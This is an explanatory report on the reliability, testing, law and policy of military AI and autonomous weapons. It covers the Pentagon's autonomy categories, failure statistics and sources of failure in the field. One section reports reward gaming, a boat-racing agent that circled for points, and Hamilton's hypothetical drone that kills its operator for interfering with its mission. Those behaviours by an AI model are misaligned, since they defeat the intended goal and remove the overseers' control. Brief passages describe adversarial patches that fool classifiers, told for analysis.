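# Reliability, ethics and policy in the development of military AI and autonomous systems

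## What are autonomous military systems, and who decides whether they are fit for use?

Autonomous military systems are machines and software that perform part of a military task without a person directing each step. They include drones that hold their own course, missiles that home in on a target, guns that shoot down incoming rockets, and programs that search sensor data for targets. Some are decades old, but progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has expanded the range of tasks machines can take over, and armed forces now have to decide which of them to hand over and on what evidence.

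Much of the demand for autonomous systems comes from the weaknesses of remote control. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. A small attack drone there typically requires three to six people, including a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides on the strike. They depend on a radio link to the drone, and when jamming, terrain or distance cuts that link, most drones fall or drift off course.

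### Autonomy by function

Autonomy is easier to define for each function than for a whole machine. The four functions that matter for weapons are navigating, finding possible targets, choosing among them, and firing. A surveillance drone that flies a planned route and corrects for wind is autonomous only in navigation. Target-recognition software does some of the finding by marking a likely vehicle on the pilot's screen, and CSIS describes it as already routine in Ukraine. An air-defence computer that ranks incoming missiles by threat does part of the choosing, but its crew still gives the order to fire. When an attack comes too fast for people to respond, some ship defences fire on an incoming missile unless a sailor stops them.

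One weapon can mix these levels. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on airfields inside Russia, small quadcopters could correct their flight path after losing the pilot's signal and use computer vision to identify and prioritise targets. Operators still picked the final target groups on their screens, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026).

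### The categories

In Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense classifies weapons by who selects the target. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, but the 2023 edition was still the latest public one in early December. The table lists the directive's three categories alongside decision-support systems, which the directive does not define.

| Category | Meaning | Popular label | Example |
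|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon system | A weapon that engages only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected | Human in the loop | A "fire and forget" missile that homes on the tank a gunner chose |
| Autonomous weapon system | A weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | Human out of the loop | Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy radar emitters from the early 1990s |
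| Operator-supervised system | An autonomous weapon whose operator can watch it and stop an engagement | Human on the loop | A ship's automatic defence against incoming missiles |
| Decision-support system | Software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions for a person to approve | None in common use | Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's software for intelligence and targeting |

Under the directive, a supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon because it selects and attacks targets by itself, although the operator can interrupt it. The popular labels, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists beside the official terms, can mislead by making supervised weapons seem less than autonomous. The directive does not separately define "lethal autonomous weapon system", the usual term in UN debates, and its rules also cover non-lethal force.

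Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends largely on how broad a group of targets may be. The Department of Defense accepts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a general class such as every tank of one model. Just Security applies this distinction to a hypothetical drone swarm. A brigade launches the swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then searches the area for individual tanks, the directive does not settle whether it is still attacking the group the commander approved or selecting new targets, which would make it an autonomous weapon.

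A weapon's category also depends on what its owner allows. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select and engage targets, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "is intended to" engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone that could select its own targets, but whose users only let it engage targets they choose, fits both definitions. The Altius drones made by the US company Anduril may be an example. Anduril has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive indicated in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort. Just Security describes this as semi-autonomous use of what could be an autonomous weapon.

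Outsiders can seldom check such claims, because the two categories may differ only in a software setting or an order to the crew. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, which its maker, STM, disputes. Russia's V2U drone reportedly finds, selects and attacks targets without an operator, but CSIS has written both that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

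The Pentagon requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" with both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The phrase has no precise official definition. A 2018 US government paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon, the domain of warfare and the situation. The standard concerns decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. Governments have not agreed on a definition of these weapons either, and a UN conference in November 2026 fell short of a treaty mandate because the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

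### Whether targeting software is a weapon

The directive classifies systems by what they do, yet people still apply it mainly to drones and munitions. CSIS considers this out of date because the decision to strike is moving into the software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and times attacks. Ukraine's Delta system illustrates this shift. Volunteers began it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in Donbas. It now takes in data from drones, satellites, acoustic detectors and civilians' reports, and is the shared software layer for a force that flies around 400 types of drone. CSIS would therefore count any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention as an autonomous weapon system, whether the agent is inside a munition or in the software that commands one.

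Just Security agrees with much of the diagnosis. It accepts that autonomy may come to lie more in a network of platforms than in any single weapon, and that AI agents that plan and execute several steps of an operation do not clearly fit the present categories. But it would keep those categories and have the Pentagon clarify where such uses fall and how the existing terms apply to current weapons.

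The two positions are closer than they look. Software that sends drones to targets nobody has approved meets the existing test on a plain reading, at least if the software and the drones count as one system. Software that only makes recommendations is harder to classify. CSIS's formal definition excludes it because a person still has to act. But CSIS also wants the directive to cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which could include most decision-support systems and much ordinary intelligence software. The choice matters because the directive does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapons, even though a bad recommendation can also kill people. Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire, and mentioned targeting recommendations as well as weapons.

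### Reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which the White House issued in June 2026, required AI for national security to have four properties and defined each of them. Reliability is the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness is the ability to keep performing when circumstances vary, including outside the conditions its designers intended. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it.

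An imaginary drone that hunts tanks shows how a system can have some of these properties without others. Its makers train and test it in a dry summer, and it is reliable in those conditions because it identifies tanks without error. In its first winter, snow hides the tanks' outlines and the drone dives at tractors, so it is not robust. A later version is robust enough to cope with snow, smoke and jamming. Its commander wants it to leave alone any tank near houses, but it is not steerable, because no setting lets the crew change how it ranks targets. Engineers fix the ranking, but the drone still cuts its radio link for the final dive. When a bus pulls up beside the tank, the crew can neither see it nor call off the attack, so they cannot control the drone even though it is working exactly as its makers intended. A drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank one time in ten would be much less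 reliable, but it could be more controllable if its crew had a live picture, an abort button and enough time to use it.

None of the four definitions contains a number, so somebody has to choose the conditions, the level of performance and the tolerable rate of error. The Department of Defense makes that choice harder by defining failure broadly to include jamming, decoys, human error and unanticipated battlefield situations as well as malfunctions. Under this definition, an enemy who fools a working sensor has caused a failure. The department also explains that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not building a weapon that never fires.

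### The legal duties

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, limits what a military may treat as acceptable. It has three main duties.

- Distinction: attackers must tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the military ones.
- Proportionality: attackers must not launch an attack if they expect it to harm civilians excessively compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
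- Precautions: those who plan or carry out an attack must take all feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians, and must call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

The duties set by the law of war fall on people, so the Department of Defense requires those who authorise, direct or operate an autonomous weapon to follow that law. A drone that can distinguish tanks from buses can help a commander comply, but the commander still has to judge whether the attack is worth the expected harm.

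### Who answers for what

No single official certifies an autonomous system as fit for use. Research agencies are involved first. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays companies and universities to attempt risky new technology. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG) advise their own governments and do much of their research in-house. All three are responsible for knowing what a technique can do and where it fails, but others decide whether to field it. The US directive on autonomous weapons largely does not apply at this stage. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in January 2023 that it does not cover science and technology work, Breaking Defense reported. Senior reviewers first see a weapon just before formal development, when its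 designers may already have made many of the decisions that affect its reliability.

Operational testers find out whether a system works in realistic conditions against an enemy who fights back. In the Pentagon, this is the job of an independent office called the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in February 2026 the office oversaw just 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one fast-track acquisition route. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for the US Congress, notes that in May 2025 the defense secretary ordered the test office to shrink its workforce. Some of the test office's staff told GAO that the services could use the fast-track route to avoid certain tests.

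Policy offices are responsible for whether a weapon complies with government policy. In the United States, the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy oversees the rules on autonomy and receives requests to approve weapons that need senior review. Legal reviewers check that a weapon is consistent with domestic and international law before the military buys or modifies it. If troops use a lawful weapon unlawfully, commanders and operators are responsible. Commanders must also limit each weapon to uses that its design, testing and approval support.

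Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives a commander's account of that responsibility. In August 2009 Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, the platoon's snipers and its machine-gun team all pointed to an approaching enemy. Ramos authorised them to fire, but the shots went to the wrong place and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos told the commander at once who had made the decision. Ramos concedes that AI that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but argues that in close combat a machine should inform the decision and never make it. The episode partly weakens that argument, since every human source agreed and was wrong. But a person was there to answer for the mistake, and critics of autonomous weapons doubt that this would still be true if a machine made the decision.

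Suppliers are responsible for building what the contract specifies and describing it accurately. Just Security warns that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. Some suppliers also want a say in how the military uses their products. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the AI company Anthropic's technology, during a dispute partly over the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The White House has since told agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on.

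### Three pressures

Everyone in this chain works under technical, ethical and political pressure. The technical pressure is to show that a system works, which takes trials, data and time. The ethical pressure is to keep attacks within the law and a person answerable for them. The political pressure is to have the system before a rival does. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" while Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine. The Pentagon's plans reflect the same urgency. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reported in December that officials had set deadlines for a new command only two months after the defense secretary proposed it.

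The three measures often agree. A drone that confuses tractors with tanks is a bad weapon by any of them. They conflict over how long to test, because troops go without the drone during each month of winter trials. They also conflict over the radio link that lets a crew stop an attack. The enemy jams that link, so a drone that must work under jamming has to finish the attack alone, and its crew can no longer correct it.

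The June memorandum orders the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also orders rigorous testing. Opinions differ on how it balances the two. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum stresses the right things about testing, steerability and controllability. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* finds restraints in it alongside the push for speed. Gallego doubts that a 90-day deadline for rewriting the directive leaves enough time to analyse the risk to US troops. Officials acknowledge that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow its existing guidelines, according to a congressional watchdog's findings reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026).

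## How reliable is reliable enough, and how can it be shown?

The US directive on autonomous weapons requires testing and training to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected, but the Department of Defense puts no figure on that confidence. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called this a softer requirement than the previous edition's "ensure". No test programme could have met the older wording, though, because a finite number of trials can show that a system probably fails less often than a given rate, but not that it will never fail.

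### A figure needs a task, a setting and a definition of failure

A supplier who calls a drone "99 percent reliable" may mean that 99 in 100 drones reach the target area, or that 99 in 100 hit the object they aimed at. Drones could meet both standards and still aim at tractors instead of tanks every time. Testers can only count failures once somebody has written down the drone's task, the conditions it must work in, and what counts as failure. For example, the task might be to hit a tank in open farmland, by day, in summer, without jamming, and failure might mean hitting anything else or hitting nothing.

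A weapon's reliability depends on where and how it is used, as the US Patriot air-defence system shows. On 25 February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a software error that made tracking less accurate the longer the system ran, and the battery had been running for over 100 hours. GAO noted that the designers had expected Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles, and to operate for only a few hours at one location. The crew at Dhahran could have learned very little from a reliability figure for that task.

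The kind of failure matters too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines software that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene to avoid danger. The software can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. The paper finds that if a log records failures without their type, even a cautious statistical analysis can be dangerously optimistic. A weapon can make the same two kinds of error. It endangers bystanders when it attacks the wrong object and friendly troops when it lets a real target go.

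Results for one component are not enough to show reliability either, because technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with operational performance (CNAS, 2025). For example, a drone's camera may recognise tanks well, but this is no use if the drone arrives after the tanks have left.

### How many trials it takes

Suppose testers want to show that a drone fails in fewer than 1 in 100 attacks. Let p be the failure rate they want to rule out. If the drone fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers commonly ask for a run so long that a drone this bad would complete it no more than 5 percent of the time:

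(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The numerator is almost exactly −3, and the denominator is close to −p when p is small, so n is roughly 3/p. The exact answer is 299 trials for a failure rate of 1 in 100 and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000. Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower therefore takes about ten times as many trials.

If one trial fails, the testers need more trials in total. They have to find the n at which the probability of zero or one failures in n trials drops to 5 percent.

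| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

Before they start, testers have to decide how many failures to allow. If they plan for 299 trials without a failure but extend the test to 473 after one failure, a drone that fails 1 time in 100 has about a 7.6 percent chance of passing, because it has two chances to pass. Allowing no failures can also reject a good drone. One that fails only once in 1,000 attacks, ten times better than the requirement, still has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 299 trials.

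The "95 percent confidence" these plans provide means that a system at the limit would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that this particular drone has a 95 percent chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

The weakest assumption is that the trials are independent. Flying 299 times over one field on one clear afternoon is close to repeating a single trial. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found that when results may depend on one another, a perfect record can justify less confidence than a record with a few failures. The reason, according to Salako and Muhammad, is that even unreliable software can go a long time without failing if easy conditions persist, so a clean run may only show that the conditions stayed easy.

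The trials must also resemble real use. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that weather, terrain, bystanders, friendly forces and enemy actions could easily combine in billions to trillions of ways. That number does not appear in the formula, so testers could estimate the average failure rate from 299 trials whether there were ten possible situations or a trillion, provided they drew the trials at random from the situations troops will meet. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) likewise asks for tests that include each important condition in proportion to how often it occurs. It also concludes that a single failed test does not prove an AI system defective.

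In war, nobody has a complete list of situations from which to draw tests, and the enemy keeps changing the situations. An average can also hide a rare condition in which the system always fails. A drone that attacks tractors whenever it snows would probably pass 299 trials if only one flight in a thousand took place in snow.

### What an update does to old evidence

All these trials apply to one version of the system, so strictly the count restarts with each new version. A team that runs 100 trials a month and updates its software every month never has more than 100 trials of the current version, however long the programme lasts. Even 100 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3 percent.

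Discarding all the old results would be wasteful, since most updates change only part of a system. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much old results should count when a self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving. In its example, if an assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count for only as much as about 120 failure-free summer ones. Extra winter driving also adds less and less. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios to 200 failure-free summer ones raised confidence that the car met its target from about 84 percent to about 90 percent.

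That case is favourable because the new conditions were probably easier and the car had not changed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. For a weapon, an assessor would have to argue that the new version is no worse than the old one and that the enemy has not made the task harder.

How much retesting an update needs depends on what it changes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that retraining a model, replacing a sensor or changing a payload can invalidate a safety claim without any obvious failure. It recommends targeted tests after minor changes and a new evaluation after major ones. It does not accept a better average benchmark score as enough reason to release an update. A drone retrained on pictures of snow, for example, might recognise more tanks overall but start to confuse hay bales with turrets.

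Designers can limit the damage by keeping safety-critical software separate from the rest. The Department of Defense recommends this partly because it lets testers quickly check changes to the non-critical parts. Separation helps little when the target-recognition model is updated, since retraining can change the model's response to any image.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even if testers know a detector's error rates precisely, a commander may not know how far to trust an alarm. In a hypothetical case, a drone surveys 10,000 objects, of which 10 are real targets. Its software detects 99 percent of the targets and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of everything else. On average, it finds about 10 targets and raises about 100 false alarms, so only about 9 percent of its alarms are correct.

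A supplier could describe this drone in very different ways. Its accuracy, the share of all objects it classifies correctly, is 99 percent. Its recall, the share of real targets it finds, is also 99 percent. Its precision, the share of alarms that are right, is only 9 percent, and this matters most to anyone near a falsely identified target. A broken detector that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 99.9 percent. Salako and Muhammad note that a more sophisticated and common way of comparing detectors, which plots the share of targets found against the share of false alarms, can also mislead when one class is much rarer than the other.

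Precision depends on where the drone flies. If the same software scanned 1,000 vehicles of which 500 were targets, it would find 495 of the targets and raise five false alarms, so 99 percent of its alarms would be right. A detector can therefore look far more reliable on a test range full of tanks than it will be over a town. A second sensor with the same error rates would raise the precision in the first example from 9 percent to about 91 percent if the two sensors' errors were unrelated, but two cameras looking through the same smoke tend to make the same mistakes.

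### When an alarm is good enough to act on

How often alarms must be right depends on what follows from a correct and a wrong attack. Let q be the probability that the object is a legitimate target, B the benefit of a correct engagement and C the harm of a wrong one, both compared with holding fire. On average, an attack gains qB and loses (1 − q)C. It does more good than harm only if

qB > (1 − q)C, which means q > C / (B + C)

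If a wrong engagement does 49 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 49/50, or 98 percent. The drone that surveyed 10,000 objects falls far short of that. To reach 98 percent with the same detection rate, it would have to cut its false alarms from 1 in 100 non-targets to about 1 in 49,000. To show that it had, testers would need to run it on nearly 150,000 independent non-targets without a single false alarm.

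Missile defence at sea has a much lower threshold because a missile that gets through may sink the ship, while a shot at a false contact usually wastes an interceptor. If the harm from that waste is one-twentieth of the benefit of a correct shot, the threshold is 1/21, or less than 5 percent. The crew should then fire even on alarms that are right only 9 percent of the time, as long as they have interceptors to spare. The alarms should also be right more often, since few other objects fly low and fast towards a warship.

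In a strike on a town, civilians far outnumber targets, so false alarms are more common. Each wrong attack may kill people, and waiting for another look often does little harm. US policy partly reflects this difference. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that the 2023 directive exempts some defensive systems from senior review, including operator-supervised weapons that protect installations from "time-critical or saturation attacks". The exemption also covers the onboard defence of crewed platforms such as ships. But an airliner near the ship would raise C enormously, so a setting that suits the open ocean could be reckless under a civilian air route.

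The formula makes a commander's assumptions visible, but it does not provide the values of B and C. There is no agreed way to weigh civilian lives against military advantage, and a favourable result does not make an attack lawful. The formula also needs an accurate probability. A score of 0.98 from the drone's software can be treated as a 98 percent probability only if tests in a similar setting show that 98 percent of objects with that score are targets.

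### Better than which human?

Using human performance as a baseline seems to avoid some of these difficulties, and the Department of Defense recommends that autonomous systems meet or exceed it. People make terrible mistakes too, as Ramos's platoon did in Afghanistan, and rejecting a machine that makes fewer of them could lead to more deaths. But the department acknowledges in its guidebook that suitable human standards may not exist, and that measures designed for people may not fit a machine's new capabilities.

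The result of comparing software with a human depends on which human the testers choose. A rested analyst at a desk will do better than a drone pilot at the end of a night shift. Since an attack drone in Ukraine usually has a crew, the fair comparison may be with a team whose members can correct one another. The task matters just as much. Software may be better than people at picking tanks out of photographs and still be worse at noticing that a family has walked into the yard. If testers require an answer for every photograph, they also take away a person's option to wait or ask for a better view.

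Comparing error rates takes many trials. If people are wrong 2 percent of the time and a machine 1 percent, testers need about 2,300 trials of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Even a lower error rate may not reduce total harm. If a machine halves the error rate but lets a force attack ten times as often, the number of wrong attacks rises fivefold.

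Machines also differ from people in how their errors cluster. Suppose 1,000 crews each make one attack a day, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of error. They will make about 10 errors a day, and hardly ever more than 25. Now suppose 1,000 identical drones replace them. The drones work perfectly except in a certain kind of haze, which occurs on one day in 100 and makes them all fail. Their long-run average is also 10 errors a day, so they would look as reliable as the crews if only averages were compared, even though all 1,000 errors come on the same day.

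If 299 drones fly in the same weather on the same day, testers should count that as about one trial of a fault triggered by weather, not 299. To show that fleet-wide failures occur on fewer than 1 in 100 days, they need 299 days without one, and the weather on those days has to vary as it will in service. An enemy who discovers the trigger can also cause failures by creating the conditions on purpose.

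When a whole fleet shares a fault, a single correction can repair every system, but each system remains exposed until the correction arrives. GAO found that, two weeks before the Patriot failure at Dhahran, US Army officials had received Israeli data showing that the system lost accuracy after running for eight hours. They modified the software, but the new version reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud struck.

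### What simulation, prior evidence and assurance cases add

Live trials are too slow and expensive to cover every condition, so testers rely heavily on simulation. According to the Department of Defense, fast simulations can run an autonomous system through trillions of scenarios, including ones too dangerous to stage. The guidebook still treats simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement. Methods that cover many situations simplify them, and a simulated drone can only encounter the kinds of smoke, mud and decoys that somebody has modelled.

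Comparing a simulator's results with live results helps, but it has the same statistical limits. Suppose a simulator leaves out an effect that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 real attacks. In 300 live attacks, testers have a 74 percent chance of never seeing it. If they don't see it, running the simulator more times won't reveal it either.

Simulation is most useful for choosing which conditions to test in live trials. The guidebook advises testers to skip conditions in which the system is already known to fail or to succeed easily, and to concentrate on those in between. This is a good way to find faults, but it does not measure the average failure rate, because the trials no longer match how often each condition occurs in use. Testers who also want that rate must reweight the results or run a separate random sample of trials.

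Testers need data that the developers have not seen. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational testers to withhold an independent test dataset from developers and to include examples unlike the training data. Developers who have seen the test data can tune the system to it, even without meaning to. The manual does not yet cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, because test procedures for them are not mature.

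Evidence from before the trials can reduce the number required. One approach is conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied to self-driving cars. The assessor states a limited belief, and the method then assumes the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with it. Say the assessor is 80 percent confident, from design analysis and earlier systems, that a drone fails no more than once in 10,000 attacks, and wants to be 95 percent confident that it fails no more than once in 1,000. In the worst case, there is an 80 percent chance that the failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 20 percent chance that it is just above 1 in 1,000. After n clean trials, the confidence is

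0.8(0.9999)^n / [0.8(0.9999)^n + 0.2(0.999)^n]

This reaches 95 percent after about 1,730 trials, compared with 2,995 in the earlier calculation. If the assessor starts out 90 percent confident, about 830 are enough. At 50 percent, the number is about 3,270, so a weak starting belief doesn't reduce the testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield and colleagues, 2021) concludes that a strong starting belief could make the amount of testing feasible for self-driving cars. The danger is that the reduction comes entirely from the starting belief, so an assessor who takes that belief from a supplier's brochure will approve the drone after fewer trials without knowing any more about it.

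An assurance case combines these kinds of evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the tank-hunting drone, the main claim might be that it attacks the wrong object less than once in 100 attacks over summer farmland. That claim rests on narrower ones: that the trials resembled real farmland, that the drone in service runs the software the testers used, and that crews will keep it out of towns. The guidebook also tells assessors to look for "defeaters", facts that would undermine a claim. If every tank in the trials stood in the open, for example, the results may not hold for tanks under camouflage nets.

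An assurance case makes missing evidence easier to find, but it cannot supply that evidence. Small doubts about each part of the case can also add up to a large doubt about the whole. If the main claim needs five narrower claims to be true and the assessor is 95 percent confident in each, confidence in all five together could be as low as 75 percent. The guidebook acknowledges that overall confidence is hard to calculate, especially when some of the evidence is a matter of judgment.

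The guidebook's task-based certification lets a force act on an assurance case without waiting for evidence about every possible use. The drone could enter service over summer farmland but would need winter trials before flying over snow. Approval for towns would require a different threshold and new trials.

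## Why do systems that pass their tests fail in the field?

Tests measure how a system performs under particular conditions, and many field failures begin when those conditions change, such as when snow falls or the enemy switches on a jammer. Systems can also fail in familiar conditions, because their designers gave them an incomplete goal or because they encounter other machines whose behaviour the designers did not foresee.

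### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. During training, software adjusts millions of numbers inside a target-recognition model until its answers match the labels on a collection of images. The model ends up relying on whatever patterns separate the pictures of tanks from the others, and these can include the colour of the soil or the angle of the camera. A change in the soil or the angle can therefore cause errors. The model still gives an answer, often a confident one, because an ordinary classifier doesn't check whether a new image resembles its training images.

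Worldcrunch describes a hypothetical example from Neil Rowe of the US Naval Postgraduate School. A system learns to recognise friendly troops from American data, in which soldiers tend to be tall, and then labels short people as enemies.

Major General Daniel Simpson described this problem in an experimental US Air Force targeting program in 2021, according to Defense One. Engineers had trained the program on data from one sensor looking at a single missile from an oblique angle. When they gave it data from another sensor looking almost straight down at several missiles, it was right about 25 percent of the time, although its confidence implied about 90 percent accuracy.

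One remedy, which Ukrainian developers have since used on a large scale, is to retrain publicly available AI models on footage from the front (Breaking Defense, 2025). But such footage goes out of date when equipment changes. In 2024 Russian crews began welding large metal sheds over their tanks to protect them from drones, and a model trained on footage of tanks from 2022 would have had no examples of the new shape.

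Retraining helps less against decoys. Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post in August 2022 that wooden replicas of rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. A good replica looks like a real launcher in images taken from far above. The two differ in weight, heat and movement, so telling them apart requires another kind of sensor or longer observation.

### Deliberate deception

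Decoys can fool both people and software, but classifiers also make mistakes that a person never would. A classifier combines evidence from hundreds of thousands of pixels in an image, so changes too small for a person to notice can add up to a different answer if they all shift the result in the same direction. According to ClearanceJobs, Matt Turek of DARPA explained in 2024 that an attacker can add such noise to sensor data, and that someone who knows the algorithm can sometimes get a similar effect with a patch or sticker on a real object. Physical patterns are harder to use than digital noise because they have to work at different distances, angles and light levels. DARPA has funded defences against both.

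An opponent may be able to fool a system without knowing its algorithm. Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes an experiment in which engineers spent six days training a detector on US Marines walking around it. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Some somersaulted and others hid under a cardboard box. A detector trained on more kinds of movement would probably catch those tricks, but its makers would still have to guess what the next group would try.

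### Jamming and lost links

A jammer drowns out the operator's radio signal with a stronger one. In open air, a signal's power falls with the square of distance. If the operator's transmitter is 10 km from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 1 km away, the jamming is about 100 times stronger than the operator's signal when it reaches the drone. The link therefore tends to fail near the target, where the operator needs it most. A trial on a range without jamming cannot reveal this weakness. A US reconnaissance drone could not work effectively at a 2026 exercise in Lithuania, where the organisers used strong jamming like Russia's, according to InternetUA's *Досвід війни в Україні допоміг німецьким виробникам дронів обійти США* (2026).

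The main answer to jamming so far is terminal guidance, in which the operator picks a target on the screen and software on the drone steers towards it even if the link drops. Reports in 2023 credited Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Saker Scout with this ability, but Breaking Defense found that the AI was still unproven in battle. According to Trench Art, large-scale use began on small quadcopters in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, and the jamming problem is largely solved for Ukraine's drone campaign.

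Terminal guidance removes the need for a link to the operator in the last part of the flight, but the drone then depends on its own camera. The software must keep tracking a target that may drive behind trees or into smoke, and nobody can correct it if it locks on to something else. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that Ukraine's AI drones could not reliably hit moving targets.

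### Goals that leave something out

Some systems do exactly what their designers rewarded and still fail. In 2016 OpenAI trained software to play a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers rewarded the software for points, assuming that if it scored well it would also finish the race. The software found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished, but on average it scored about 20 percent higher than human players.

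Tests often miss this kind of fault because they measure the same quantity that training did. The boat was an excellent racer if judged only by points. A drone scored only on vehicles destroyed could look just as good while ignoring people standing beside those vehicles.

The best-known military example is a thought experiment that Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described in 2023. In it, a drone killed its operator for interfering with its mission to destroy missile sites. Hamilton seemed at first to be describing an actual simulation, but he soon clarified that nobody had run one, Worldcrunch reported. He still called the result a "plausible outcome". The example illustrates the risk but isn't evidence of how often it occurs.

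### Several autonomous systems together

Two systems can each pass their own tests and still fail when they interact. Michael Eisen, a biologist, documented a simple case on Amazon in 2011. One bookseller's software set its price for a book about flies at 0.9983 times a rival's price. The rival's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each rule made sense alone, but together they raised the price by about 27 percent each round, until the book cost more than $23 million. At that rate, a price of $100 would reach $23 million in about 52 rounds.

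Military systems can also interact physically. Reuters reported in August 2025 that during a US Navy test off California, one drone boat stalled and another, from a different manufacturer, ran into it and vaulted over its deck. Two patrol drones from opposing sides could also repeat the booksellers' mistake if each responded to the other's approach by moving closer.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ukraine's roughly 400 types of drone make about 79,800 possible pairs, not counting larger groups or software updates. The enemy's systems are also unavailable for joint trials.

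### Language models and agents

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can summarise intelligence and draft plans. An agent is a language model that can also act, for example by running programs or filling in forms.

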